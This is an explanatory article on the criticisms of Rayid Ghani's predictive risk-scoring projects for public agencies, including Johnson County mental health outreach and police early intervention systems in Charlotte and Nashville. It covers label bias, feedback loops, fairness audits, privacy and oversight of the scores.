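# Criticisms of Rayid Ghani's predictive public-sector projects and his responses

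## How Ghani's risk-scoring projects work and what critics object to

Rayid Ghani is a professor of machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. He builds prediction systems for governments and nonprofits that don't have nearly enough staff to attend to everyone. Each system gives every person in an agency's records a risk score, which estimates how likely a specific event is within a set period, such as a return to jail within a year. Staff then start with the people who have the highest scores. Civil liberties advocates and scholars of algorithms object to governing this way, particularly when the scores are based on police and court records, as they are in several of Ghani's projects.

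Ghani directed analytics research at Accenture Labs and was chief scientist of Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign. At the University of Chicago he founded the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, a summer program in which small teams of trainee data scientists work on a problem that a government or nonprofit brings to them. He later moved to Carnegie Mellon and took the fellowship with him. One of its 2016 teams began the project in Johnson County, Kansas, which has since led to a randomized trial.

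### From old records to a phone call

A typical project starts with an agency that has enough staff to phone or visit only a small share of the people who could use its help each year. Ghani's team gathers the agency's past records, often from several departments, and links the entries that belong to the same person. The team and the agency then choose a label, the recorded event that the model will learn to predict. From everything on file before a given date, the team computes a long list of facts about each person (age, number of past jail stays, time since the last ambulance call), and an algorithm searches for combinations that tended to precede the event in the following year. The team tests the resulting model on data from a later year that was not used to build it. If the model does well, the team uses it to score everyone in the agency's current records, and the agency makes a priority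 list of the highest-ranked people, limited to the number its staff can handle. Staff then carry out the intervention, such as a phone call from a caseworker.

A label such as a jail booking, the entry a jail makes when it takes someone in, records only that police or a court sent a person there, not that the person committed an offense, was ill, or would have welcomed a call.

Precision and recall measure how good a priority list is. Suppose a county has records on 1,000 people, 100 of them will go to jail in the coming year, and staff can contact 50. If 30 of the 50 people on the list go to jail, its precision is 60%, the share of people on the list who go to jail. Its recall is 30%, because it included 30 of the 100 people who went to jail. A random list would have a precision of about 10%. Even a perfect list of 50 would have a recall of only 50%, because staff can't contact all 100 people.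 In Johnson County, Ghani's teams chose their models by precision on a list of the size the county could work through.

### Johnson County, Kansas

Johnson County, a mostly suburban area outside Kansas City, had about 575,000 residents at the time of the project. Its jail, ambulance service and public mental health center dealt with many of the same people but rarely shared data about them. In *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions* (2017), Salomon, Bauman and colleagues, including Ghani, joined the three sets of records for the first time.

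The jail and court system supplied about 100,000 bookings, with charges, bail amounts and probation records. The ambulance service supplied about 200,000 entries, including paramedics' first impressions of their patients. The mental health center supplied diagnoses, programs and discharge reasons, drawn from more than a million recorded services to nearly 20,000 people. County staff replaced names, addresses and Social Security numbers with codes before sharing the data, according to Sullivan, a county official who wrote about the partnership. The combined file covered 127,000 people, about a tenth of whom appeared in at least two of the three systems. It did not include private therapists or police encounters that ended without a booking.

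The team predicted which people who had already been through both the jail and the mental health center would be booked into jail in the next 12 months. The list had 200 names because the county could work with 200 people in a year. Mental health caseworkers were to contact them, on the theory that many had drifted out of care. The data gave this theory some support, since the median person on the list had last dealt with the center 1,036 days earlier, compared with 790 days for everyone else.

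Salomon and colleagues trained and selected their models on data up to 2014 and held back 2015 for testing. They chose a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a person's history. Of the 200 people it ranked highest at the start of 2015, 102 went to jail that year, a precision of 51%. Those 102 people had 183 bookings and spent 6,762 days in jail, an average of a little over two months each. The test used past data, so the project had not called any of the 200.

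The paper describes this as nearly 500% better than random and 25% better than simple heuristics. The first figure loosely means five times as good. *Connecting the Dots for Better Outcomes*, by Bauman, reports that about one in ten of the 4,100 people in the pool went to jail that year, so 200 people chosen at random would have included about 20 of them. The comparison with heuristics matters more because, as Bauman acknowledges, caseworkers do not choose people at random. A rule that flagged anyone with a jail booking in the past year was right about 40% of the people it selected, and adding a question about how closely spaced a person's contacts with public services were raised that to 42%. The machine learning model found about 20 more people than this two-question rule. Its margin was wider in jail time, since the people it identified spent 37% more days in jail than those the rule identified.

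The researchers wrote both rules to imitate what a sensible expert might do. Neither was the county's actual practice, and the researchers did not measure the choices of real caseworkers, so it is unknown how far the model improves on human judgement in Johnson County.

The list contained only a quarter of the roughly 410 people in the pool who went to jail in 2015, though even a perfect list of 200 would have missed half. Bauman also writes of a chance to divert up to 18 years of jail time. That is the total served by the 102 people on the list who were jailed. Reaching it would require every call to succeed, and old records could not show whether calls work at all.

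### The field trial

Ghani's group and the county studied that question in a randomized trial. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in a preprint dated September 2025, though people entered the trial between May 2019 and January 2020. In the meantime, a later summer team, whose work appears in Data Science for Social Good's *Reducing Recidivism and Improving Outcomes for People with Complex Health Needs*, had added police and public health records to the data. By January 2021 the linked file covered 1,475,890 people, more than twice the county's population, because it included anyone who had dealt with one of the services, resident or not.

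In the last year of past data used to test the updated model, 82 of the 100 people it ranked highest went to jail. The model did only 12% better than ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year.

For the trial, the model scored about 8,000 county residents each month. All had been in jail within the past three years and had some recorded sign of a mental health or substance use problem. A random draw split them into an outreach group and a control group. Each month, the county's Mobile Crisis Response Team, a unit of mental health workers, received 100 names from the outreach group: 40 from the top of the ranking, 40 from the middle and 20 from the bottom. The workers did not know which part of the ranking each name came from. The researchers spread the names this way because the model predicts who will return to jail, not whom a call will help. They suspected that people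 at the very top might have needs too severe for a phone call and a knock on the door to help.

The trial pointed the other way. Effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent in the middle and at the bottom, and the largest benefits appeared at the top. The estimates for that highest-risk group, over the following year, were these. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if outreach had no effect; researchers usually look for less than 0.05.)

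| Outcome | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a service of the county mental health center | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Entered one of the center's programs | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
| Ambulance run | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
| Arrest in the county's two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
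| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

Outreach got more of the highest-risk people into mental health care, but it is unclear whether it kept them out of jail. The estimate for bookings, the event the model predicts, is compatible with anything from a fall of about twelve points to a rise of about five. The drop in days in jail is large enough to matter if it is real, and Rodolfa and colleagues call the justice results suggestive, which seems right. The pandemic makes all of these results harder to interpret because it overlapped with part of every participant's follow-up year, monthly jail bookings fell by about 40%, and the crisis team replaced its home visits with letters. The manuscript is also clearly a draft. It gives 3,221 participants in the text but 1,523 unique individuals in a table, and has a placeholder where the funders' names belong.

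The trial did not compare the model with a simpler way of choosing names, and a separate program in the same county shows why that comparison would be useful. Jail staff give people a short mental health questionnaire at booking, and an outreach team tries to reach those whose answers suggest serious mental illness. *Reducing Re-Arrests through Light-Touch Mental Health Outreach*, by Batistich, Evans and Phillips, found that after this outreach began, the share of such people back in jail within 60 days fell by 7.8 percentage points more among county residents than among non-residents. The study was not a randomized trial, but it offers some evidence that outreach helps. It also points to a limitation of the 2016 model, which covered only past clients of the county's center. The effect was larger for people with symptoms and no history of mental health care, whom the model would not have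 scored.

### Where the work stands

Sullivan expected the county to start using the first system in 2018. Policy Research Associates, a behavioral health consultancy, later reported that the crisis team phoned and visited people whom the predictions ranked as high risk, and that a pilot extended the method to overdose and suicide. Neighboring Douglas County has joined the work, and Data Science for Social Good's *Reducing the Impact of Behavioral Health Crises* (2022) aimed to predict such crises in both counties.

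Both counties also score people with their own methods. County News' *Data analysis leads to better treatment for frequent users of social services* reported in April 2023 that Douglas County's algorithm gave different weights to ambulance rides, emergency room visits and contacts with the justice system. The National Association of Counties' *Familiar Faces Initiative Case Study* describes a Johnson County working group, formed in 2022, that maintains an algorithm to identify "familiar faces", people who keep cycling through jail and emergency services. A crisis team of eight follows up on the names. These accounts don't make clear how much of today's outreach in either county depends on Ghani's models. Ghani lists the partnership with both counties in *Projects, Programs, and Open Source Tools*, while Rodolfa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "much work remains to fully implement, monitor,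 and improve this system". Their trial appears to be the latest published evidence on outcomes.

### Offering help and directing punishment

In Johnson County, a high score leads to an offer of care. Many of the fellowship's projects work similarly. *Data Science for Social Good is Making a Mark, Starting a Movement* (Data-Smart City Solutions, 2016) described models for identifying Milwaukee students at risk of contact with the juvenile justice system and Tulsa third-graders at risk of not finishing high school, so that schools could step in early. A Nashville project that flagged police officers for intervention is closer to discipline. By contrast, when a judge consults a risk score before setting bail, a high score can keep someone in jail.

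A bail score that is wrongly high can get a harmless person detained, while a wrongly high outreach score takes up an hour of a caseworker's time and leads to a phone call someone did not need. The more serious error in outreach is missing a person who needed the call, and Salomon and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they wanted to be sure they were "not missing individuals due to biases in our data". For the same reason, Rodolfa and colleagues judge fairness by whether recall, the share of people returning to jail whom the model selects, is equal across racial groups. Before any correction, their model selected white people who returned to jail at a 50% higher rate than non-white people who did. This disparity would have harmed white people if a high score led to detention, but because it led to an offer of care, it disadvantaged non-white people.

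A priority list for help still rations that help. At the 2023 meeting that County News covered, Ghani told county officials that efficiency could mean serving the people who are cheapest to help or making the most difference for those who suffer the greatest inequities. He said that choosing between such aims leads to "uncomfortable conversations". Whether the list leads to help or punishment also depends entirely on what an agency does with it. The Johnson County score forecasts who will go to jail, and a police department could use it as easily as a clinic could.

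Few critics name Ghani. Most have written about risk prediction in general, often with bail scores or policing software in mind, but their arguments also apply to his projects. They point out that arrest and jail records reflect where police look as well as what people do. A model trained on those records can direct attention back to the same people, creating a feedback loop in which new records seem to confirm its predictions. Civil liberties advocates add that linking jail, ambulance and medical files gives the state more information about people who may only have asked for help, and that an agency can later use the scores for other purposes. The scholar Ben Green and others argue that better prediction can make an unjust institution look sound and so reduce pressure for deeper reform.

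## Flawed records, feedback loops and the reply from audits

When police watch some people more closely than others, a model that learns from jail bookings will rank those people higher. Researchers call this label bias, meaning that the recorded event differs from what it stands for, and more so for some groups than for others. Critics developed this argument about software that directs police patrols, so it applies to Ghani's projects only by extension.

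In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford studied 13 US jurisdictions with both predictive policing programs and a documented history of unlawful or biased policing. In nine of them, the software appears to have drawn on records from the years of misconduct. In New Orleans, for example, federal investigators found that officers had improperly arrested transgender residents, sometimes on fabricated evidence. Some arrests relied on an archaic "crimes against nature" law, and people convicted under it made up about 40% of the local sex offender registry. A model trained on that registry would treat them like any other sex offender.

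Richardson and her co-authors argue that missing records are just as serious. A software company can delete an entry it knows to be false, but it cannot fill in one that nobody recorded. Their evidence about the software is circumstantial, because they matched the dates of misconduct with the dates of the data and did not measure how much any model's predictions changed.

### How the records drift apart

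Suppose two neighborhoods, North and South, each have 1,000 drug offenses a year. The city has ten patrol teams, and each team records ten offenses a year wherever it works. Out of habit, the city starts with six teams in North and four in South, so North produces 60 records and South 40. If the city keeps dividing its teams in proportion to the records, the split will stay at six and four, and the records will never reveal that the neighborhoods are the same. If it moves one team each year to the neighborhood with more records, the gap widens:

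| Year | Teams in North | Teams in South | Offenses recorded in North | Offenses recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

After five years the files show 400 offenses in North and 100 in South, although offending was equal throughout.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a more general version in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, with odds set by past records, and adds any crime found there to the records. When the areas have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If the records start with one crime in each area, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. When 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other turn up a crime,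 all patrols eventually go to the second area. Its share of new records is always slightly larger than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising.

Calls from residents weaken the loop, since people report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues tested this with figures from Oakland, California, where a fair split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier of two areas. When the simulation used only crimes that patrols discovered, it ended up sending 100% there. If residents' reports count equally, the formula in the paper gives about 60%. That result assumes residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, which the researchers doubt. They propose a correction that discards more of the crimes found in heavily patrolled areas, but it may fail if patrols find crime more easily in one area than in another.

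The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared police records with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large policing software company, on the police records and found that it would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people. When they assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the software sends them, its forecasts concentrated increasingly on the same places.

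Critics of the study noted that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drug crime was a useful test because surveys offer an independent comparison, and that the feedback loop can start even from representative data. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not use the software's predictions. It also reported a later study by PredPol's founders, which found that people of color made up about the same share of arrests in Los Angeles whether software or human analysts chose the locations. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, though both may have sent police to the wrong places.

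Newer simulations also suggest that the loop is common but not inevitable. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used Baltimore crime data and found that bias grew in most scenarios with all three systems it tested. The exceptions came when the pattern of reported crime shifted and drew police to different neighborhoods.

### When a high score leads to help

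Outreach lacks the step that drives the feedback loop in policing, because a call from a mental health worker does not add an arrest to anyone's file. But acting on the predictions can distort the records in other ways.

As in Johnson County, the design keeps people with no records off the list. In Los Angeles, Ghani's team scored only the 415,614 people with more than one past case or booking, out of about 1.5 million in the files. Someone who is ill but unknown to these agencies gets no call, so no new record is created, and that person cannot appear on the next list either.

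Outreach also creates records. In the Johnson County trial, it brought more of the highest-risk people into mental health care, so a later model would have more treatment history for them. It is unclear whether that would raise or lower their future scores.

Successful outreach could also make a good model look bad. Suppose 50 of the 100 people on a list would go to jail without help, and calls keep ten of them out. The files will show 40 bookings, and the list's precision will seem to have fallen from 50% to 40%. A model retrained on those files might score such people as low risk and stop selecting them. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020), a paper Ghani co-wrote about the Los Angeles project, acknowledges this problem and gives the example of job training, where nobody can tell which trainees would have found work anyway. A control group, like the one in the Johnson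 County trial, helps because it shows what happens without the calls. However, that trial's estimate for bookings was too imprecise to establish whether outreach had changed the labels.

If police took part in outreach, the original feedback loop could return. An officer who visits someone on the list might discover an old warrant and make an arrest, and the booking would seem to confirm the prediction. The Johnson County trial, which used mental health workers, did not test this possibility.

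How much label bias matters also depends on the purpose of the list. If the aim is to keep people out of jail, a booking is the right event to predict even when the policing behind it is unfair, because an unfair arrest still puts someone in jail. Rodolfa and colleagues make a similar argument for Los Angeles, where prosecutors would use a prepared plan only if the person returned with a new case. They also warn against treating the scores as a measure of criminality. The argument is a good one for that purpose, but it doesn't help if the aim is to find people with untreated mental illness, because those whom police never arrest would appear to need no help.

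### Ghani's warning and his remedy

Ghani described the problem himself in a July 2016 NPR interview published by GBH (2016), a few months before Lum and Isaac's paper appeared. He said that if it was "really hard to complain about police misconduct", the data would include only the most determined complainants. A model trained on those complaints would find more cases of the same kind, and its "future predictions will be extremely biased". He said his team spent a lot of time on how to detect and correct such bias.

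By October 2018 Ghani had a more specific proposal, according to Which-50's *Governments Should Independently Audit AI Tools For Fairness*. He wanted governments to define their fairness goals, have someone other than the developer audit the system against those goals, and publish the results before using the system. Richardson and her co-authors also call for independent auditing, so the disagreement is mainly over what an audit must examine. The audits in Ghani's own papers do not meet his standard because the teams that built the models also audited them.

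They used Aequitas, which Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (*Aequitas*, 2018) released as free software. The user uploads a table of each person's score or selection, recorded outcome, and traits such as race, sex and age, then chooses a reference group. For each group, Aequitas calculates the rates at which the model selected people and made each kind of error, and divides them by the reference group's rates. Under the commonly used 80% rule, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 passes. The report shows which groups fall outside that range. Aequitas treats the recorded outcome as the true one.

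Early users found the number of measures confusing, so the developers added a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a suitable measure. The tree focuses on how often people are wrongly selected if a high score leads to punishment, and on how often they are wrongly left out if it leads to help. When there is only enough help for a small share of those who need it, the current version recommends recall parity, the test of equal recall across groups that the researchers applied in Johnson County.

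The 2018 version recommended a different measure for such cases, the false omission rate, which is the share of people left off the list who go on to have the event. The Los Angeles figures show why that doesn't work for a short list. Of the 415,614 people the model scored, 18,374, or 4.42%, had a new case or booking within six months. Even a perfect list of 150 would lower the rate among everyone else only to 4.39%. Comparing this rate between groups therefore shows how often each group returns, but almost nothing about the model.

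The choice of measure can change which group seems to be at a disadvantage. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model for an unnamed city whose figures closely match those from Los Angeles. Among people left off the list, 5.6% of Black people returned, compared with 3.5% of white people, so Black people seemed to be at a disadvantage. The Los Angeles team used recall and found that Black and white people fared about equally, while Hispanic people were at a disadvantage.

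### What it cost to equalize recall

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office wanted to offer social service plans instead of ordinary prosecution to people likely to return with minor offenses, and it could prepare about 150 plans at a time. In a test on data from the first half of 2017, 109 of the 150 people the model ranked highest had a new case or booking, a precision of 72.7%. Because the list was so short, recall was low for every racial and ethnic group. The highest recall for any group was 0.81%, compared with 0.66% for white people and less than that for Hispanic people.

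To equalize recall, the researchers ranked people within each group and gave each group its own cutoff, keeping the total at 150. Precision fell to 70.7%, so the list contained 106 people who returned instead of 109. They also calculated that the list would have to grow to 218 to bring every group up to the highest recall without removing anyone. Separate cutoffs by race may be legally risky in the United States. Rodolfa and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about whether *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court employment ruling, would prohibit them.

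Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested the same method in four other settings:

| Setting | Predicted event | List size | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking | 500 people | White and non-white people |
| San Jose, California | Serious housing violation | 500 properties | Higher- and lower-income areas |
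| El Salvador | Student dropping out | 10,000 students | Students over the usual age for their grade and others |
| DonorsChoose, a school crowdfunding site | Project missing its funding goal | 1,000 projects | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

Before the adjustment, the disparity in recall reached 250% in El Salvador, far higher than in Johnson County. The researchers chose cutoffs using one period's data and tested them on a later period. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every setting. The DonorsChoose case used public data and was not a project with the organization.

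Simpler remedies worked less well. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) found in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* that hiding race from the Johnson County models made them slightly less fair on average. Only methods with separate cutoffs removed disparities consistently across all four settings.

These results are strong evidence against the common assumption that making a model fairer must greatly reduce its accuracy, at least for short lists. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that swapping a few names loses little accuracy because many people just below the cutoff are also likely to have the event. They expect the loss could be greater with longer lists, or when a model predicts much less accurately for one group. But both precision and recall in these studies are calculated from the records that critics distrust.

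### Equal recall with unequal records

Suppose two groups of the same size each have 100 people who need help. The records capture 80 of them in the first group and only 40 in the second, perhaps because fewer people in the second group have ever used a public clinic. A model finds half of the recorded cases in each group, so Aequitas reports a recall of 50% for both, and the model passes. But it has found 40 of the people who need help in the first group and only 20 in the second.

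The share of people in need whom the model reaches is its recall multiplied by the share of need that the records capture. Equal recall across groups therefore means equal help only if the records are equally complete for each group. The real gap could be smaller if the list included some people whose need nobody had recorded, but Aequitas would count them as mistakes.

In the Los Angeles study, the researchers also offered the city a more ambitious option that could make this worse. It aims to reduce existing disparities by giving proportionally higher recall to groups that return more often. In the example, the first group appears to have twice as much need, so its recall would be twice as high, and the split of the 60 people reached would change from 40 and 20 to 48 and 12. That would make sense if the records measured need accurately, but here it moves help away from the group whose need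 is less visible.

Detecting this problem requires evidence from outside the model's own data, such as the health survey that Lum and Isaac compared with drug arrests.

### Auditing the whole process

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) reports a wider audit of Barcelona's public employment service, where staff use a search platform to choose candidates for employers. The audit examined about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022 and covered seven stages, from the employer's job description to the final choice. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant, so an audit of the overall result would have found no gender bias.

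The results were different at the earlier stages, where 9.0% of women made the shortlist for full-time jobs compared with 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76 that fails the 80% rule. Women also did worse for mid-salary jobs, and in 15 of 20 sectors the service matched them to lower-paying vacancies than it did men. The audit also found no candidates aged 55 or over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell could see that gap only by comparing the files with a labor force survey, because no one can calculate an error rate for people who aren't in the data.

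The audit could not separate the effects of the platform, the staff and the pool of candidates, and older people may be missing partly because of how the data was prepared. Galdón-Clavell also works for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so she has an interest in showing they are needed. Still, the missing age group is a real example of the problem in the two-group calculation.

Her paper also describes the weak results of a law similar to Ghani's proposal. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but a study of 391 employers found that only 5% had posted one. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios that passed the 80% rule. Employers with bad results may not have published them.

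Ghani and his co-authors accept in their papers that a fair model is not enough, and in the Los Angeles study they call for checks on whether programs work equally well for different groups. In Johnson County, a full audit would also need data from outside the linked files. It could use a health survey to estimate how many people in each group have untreated mental illness, then measure how many of them the model scores, how many the crisis team reaches and how many get care.

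## Surveillance, control of the scores and human oversight

People who call an ambulance after an overdose tell the paramedics what happened so that they can be treated. In Johnson County, a record of that call can be linked to the person's jail bookings and clinic visits, and can influence whether a county worker phones them months later. Civil liberties advocates object that linking records this way exposes people who never agreed to it, and that an agency can later use the linked records for other purposes. They make this argument about data linkage in general, so it applies to Ghani's project by extension.

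The county was sharing records between agencies well before Ghani's fellows arrived. According to Policy Research Associates, the county has tracked people through jail and court in a single database since 1993, and in 2008 it combined that database with information from other agencies in a system called My Resource Connection. Its data sources include the county's mental health, public health, ambulance and aging departments, the state prison system and 17 law enforcement agencies. Ghani's project put such records to a new use, ranking people by predictions of what might happen to them.

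The model scored only about one in 180 people in the linked file each month, so most of them lose privacy and get nothing in return. Replacing names with codes protects people from curious researchers but not from the county, which needs names and phone numbers to make the calls.

The worry about later uses is also realistic, since the county went on to try the method on overdose and suicide. This extension seems humane, and the same mental health workers make the calls. But it also shows how little work it takes to use existing data to predict something new. Because the data system includes 17 law enforcement agencies, a firm rule about who may see the scores is the most important protection.

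The county can also find people through the jail's mental health questionnaire, which is less intrusive because it does not need their ambulance history. But the questionnaire reaches people only once they are in jail, while the model can pick out someone who was last there two years ago. Whether the linked file is worth the intrusion depends on how many people it helps whom the questionnaire would miss.

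### When the people watched are police officers

In Charlotte, North Carolina, Ghani's team applied the same approach to police officers. The work began in 2015 as part of a White House initiative on police data. It aimed to replace the police department's early intervention system, a personnel tool that flags officers who may be at risk of misconduct or other harmful incidents. A flag can lead to counseling or extra training.

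Officers raised privacy objections of their own. *Human Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville* (Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) recalls that the White House initiative also encouraged departments to publish data, and that an unclear press release led many officers to believe the researchers would make their home addresses public. Officers also worried that the department would send their records off site with names attached. The project "almost ended before it began". The researchers, including Ghani, responded by riding along on patrols and meeting a focus group that included skeptical officers. Some of the group's suggestions, such as counting how many suicide calls an officer had answered, became useful inputs to the model.

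The old system, in use since 2005, counted incidents. Crystal Cody, who managed it, described it to the Charlotte public radio station WFAE (2016) as three strikes within a set period of at most 180 days. Firing a gun could be a strike, but so could a traffic accident or a complaint about rudeness. The thresholds were the same for officers on the midnight shift in a high-crime area and those working mornings in the business district. At one point the system flagged nearly two-thirds of the force in a year, more than supervisors could review properly. Officers could also see the thresholds and avoid reaching them, sometimes by not reporting what they had done.

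*Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, by Carton, Helsby and colleagues, describes the replacement as it stood in 2016. They computed 432 facts about each officer from records of arrests, traffic stops, dispatches, training and second jobs, and from data on the neighborhoods the officer patrolled. The model used these to predict whether the officer would have an "adverse event" in the next year.

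That label came from the department's internal affairs files. It covered complaints that investigators upheld and uses of force they found unjustified, as well as car accidents and injuries they judged preventable. A high score could therefore mean that an officer was likely to hurt someone or to have a preventable car accident. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that some departments screen out complaints before recording them, that officers do not always report events faithfully, and that Charlotte resolved almost all of these cases internally. So the model learned to predict what the department was willing to hold against its officers. Ghani warned of the same problem in 2016, in places where complaining is hard.

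### Three sets of accuracy figures

Carton and colleagues compared both systems on past data. The precision and recall figures below follow from their counts.

| | Old threshold system | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged | 667 | 475 |
| Flagged officers who had an adverse event | 43 | 48 |
| Flagged officers who did not | 624 | 427 |
| Officers with an adverse event whom the system missed | 40 | 35 |
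| Precision | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| Recall | 52% | 58% |

The new model found 12% more of the officers who went on to have an adverse event than the old rule did, and it raised 32% fewer false alarms, but nine out of ten of its flags were still wrong. The old rule was very weak. If the department had picked 667 of the 1,509 officers at random, it would have found about 37 of the 83 who had an adverse event, only six fewer than the rule found.

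Other accounts give different numbers. Bloomberg News' *Cities Turn to Software to Predict When Police Will Go Rogue* (2020) reported 10% to 20% more correct flags and up to 50% fewer false ones. These ranges match preliminary results from April 2016 and include the paper's figures. Chicago Booth Review's *Machine learning can improve police departments' early-intervention systems* (2021) reported 75% more correct flags and 22% fewer false ones, citing a 2017 article by the team in a criminal justice journal.

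A different cutoff is unlikely to explain the gap, although a longer list usually catches more of the right people and raises more false alarms. Applied to the officers in the table, the later percentages would mean about 75 correct flags and 487 false ones. To get there from the 2016 results, the model would have to flag another 87 officers and be right about 27 of them, or 31%, after being right about only 10% of the officers it ranked higher. A model that ranks people sensibly does not become three times as accurate further down its list. The later test probably used a different model, period or definition of an adverse event, so the two results should not be treated as measurements of the same thing.

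The team found further problems while preparing the system for daily use and reported them in *Tech Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville* (2018). The early tests had included officers from neighboring departments, who used Charlotte's computers but could never appear in its internal affairs files. Correcting this made the model look better. More troublingly, when the team trained the same type of model twice on the same data, precision among the top 100 stayed the same but many of the names changed. A random forest involves some chance, and the team needed at least 10,000 decision trees before two runs would agree on more than 90% of the officers. The best model in the 2016 paper had 50 trees. Accuracy figures don't show this arbitrariness, which would matter a great deal to an officer flagged because of it.

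### Benchmark and the closed model

The researchers had founded a start-up called Flag Analytics to sell the system, according to UChicago News' *Using data science to confront policing challenges*. In 2018 the University of Chicago licensed the technology to another company, Benchmark Analytics, which the university partly owns. Ghani helped arrange the license, according to the Polsky Center's *UChicago Alums, Researchers Develop Evidence-Based Police Force Management and Early Intervention System*.

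By 2020 Ghani had misgivings, telling Bloomberg News that he had taken no part in Benchmark's adaptation of the models and was "very uncomfortable" with the company describing its product as "based on" his team's software. Anyone could inspect the original code, but Benchmark has changed the model and keeps its changes secret as proprietary. The published tests therefore describe a different model from the one Benchmark's customers use, and outsiders cannot check how much the two differ.

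The marketing doesn't fill the gap. First Sign now appears under the name Benchmark Cambridge, which advertises "85% model precision", more than eight times the precision in the Charlotte paper. That might be true of a very short list or a very broad definition of an adverse event, but the figure means little without the list's length or the definition.

Bloomberg News also obtained results from Nashville, which first worked with Ghani's team and then signed a three-year, $455,000 contract with Benchmark. Since 2016, the two versions of the system had flagged officers 367 times. About half of the flagged officers received a complaint within a year, almost 70 were eventually suspended, and four resigned or lost their jobs.

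These figures lack a comparison group. The system would have added almost nothing if 45% of unflagged officers on similar shifts also received complaints, but it would have been very good at finding the right people if only 10% did. A complaint is also a looser standard than the upheld complaints in Charlotte. The models that produced the flags changed as well. Naveed and colleagues write that Nashville began by predicting any violation, including minor uniform offenses, and then switched to incidents serious enough for dismissal or a suspension of several days. A supervisor who knows about a flag may also watch that officer more closely and find more to punish, which would be another feedback loop.

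Even a good comparison of complaint rates would show only that the model can predict. To test whether the interventions work, the team planned to compare officers just inside the top 5% with officers just outside it, since the two groups should be nearly alike except that one gets attention. No benefit had emerged by 2020. Bloomberg News reported that Ghani's team could never trace a fall in complaints or misconduct to the system, and Ghani called its possible impact modest at best. The wider evidence is also thin. In *Early intervention systems for police*, Gullion and King (2020) found only eight suitable studies, whose results were generally positive but inconsistent. Carton and colleagues note that where complaints did fall, officers may have behaved better or simply done less policing.

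The commercial product is still in use. In August 2026 a Nashville council member introduced a resolution to amend the city's Benchmark contract, and The Pamphleteer's *RS2026-2241* (2026) listed the resolution for September 1. Estella Patterson, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, became Charlotte's police chief in December 2025, according to the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *Our Organization*. It is unclear whether the department still runs the model she helped develop.

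Benchmark Cambridge now also sells tools that identify struggling and outstanding officers and estimate a department's risk of losing staff. Some officers may welcome a tool that identifies those who are struggling, but officers who accepted monitoring to prevent misconduct did not thereby agree to let their employer estimate who is about to quit. Civil liberties advocates warn about this kind of later use of data, which in this case affects the police.

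### Who gets to see the scores

Two critics who commented on these systems in the Bloomberg article come closest to criticizing Ghani's police work directly, although their remarks concern Benchmark and the market around it. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, said that enthusiasm for new tools rises after every policing controversy and that the tools seldom change much. He said companies can "sell the hope of police accountability" even when they can't sell the real thing. Departments were buying the tools before anyone knew whether they worked. The lack of any measured fall in misconduct supports Ferguson's view, but it doesn't show that the tools are useless.

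Sarah Brayne, a sociologist at the University of Texas at Austin, asked who would learn that an officer who killed somebody had for months been among the ten with the highest risk scores in the department. If only the police have the scores, they remain the only ones who can hold themselves to account. Charlotte keeps the names of flagged officers private, so a resident there could not find out whether the department had ignored a warning.

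Publishing the names of flagged officers would be a poor remedy, because on the 2016 figures about nine in ten of them would be wrongly identified. An outside body could instead hold the scores and examine them after a serious incident. Departments could also publish totals for the officers flagged, the actions supervisors took, and the flagged officers who later had complaints upheld. Regular public reporting is possible, since New York City issues an *Early Intervention Program 2024 Annual Public Progress Report* on its own system, which uses thresholds.

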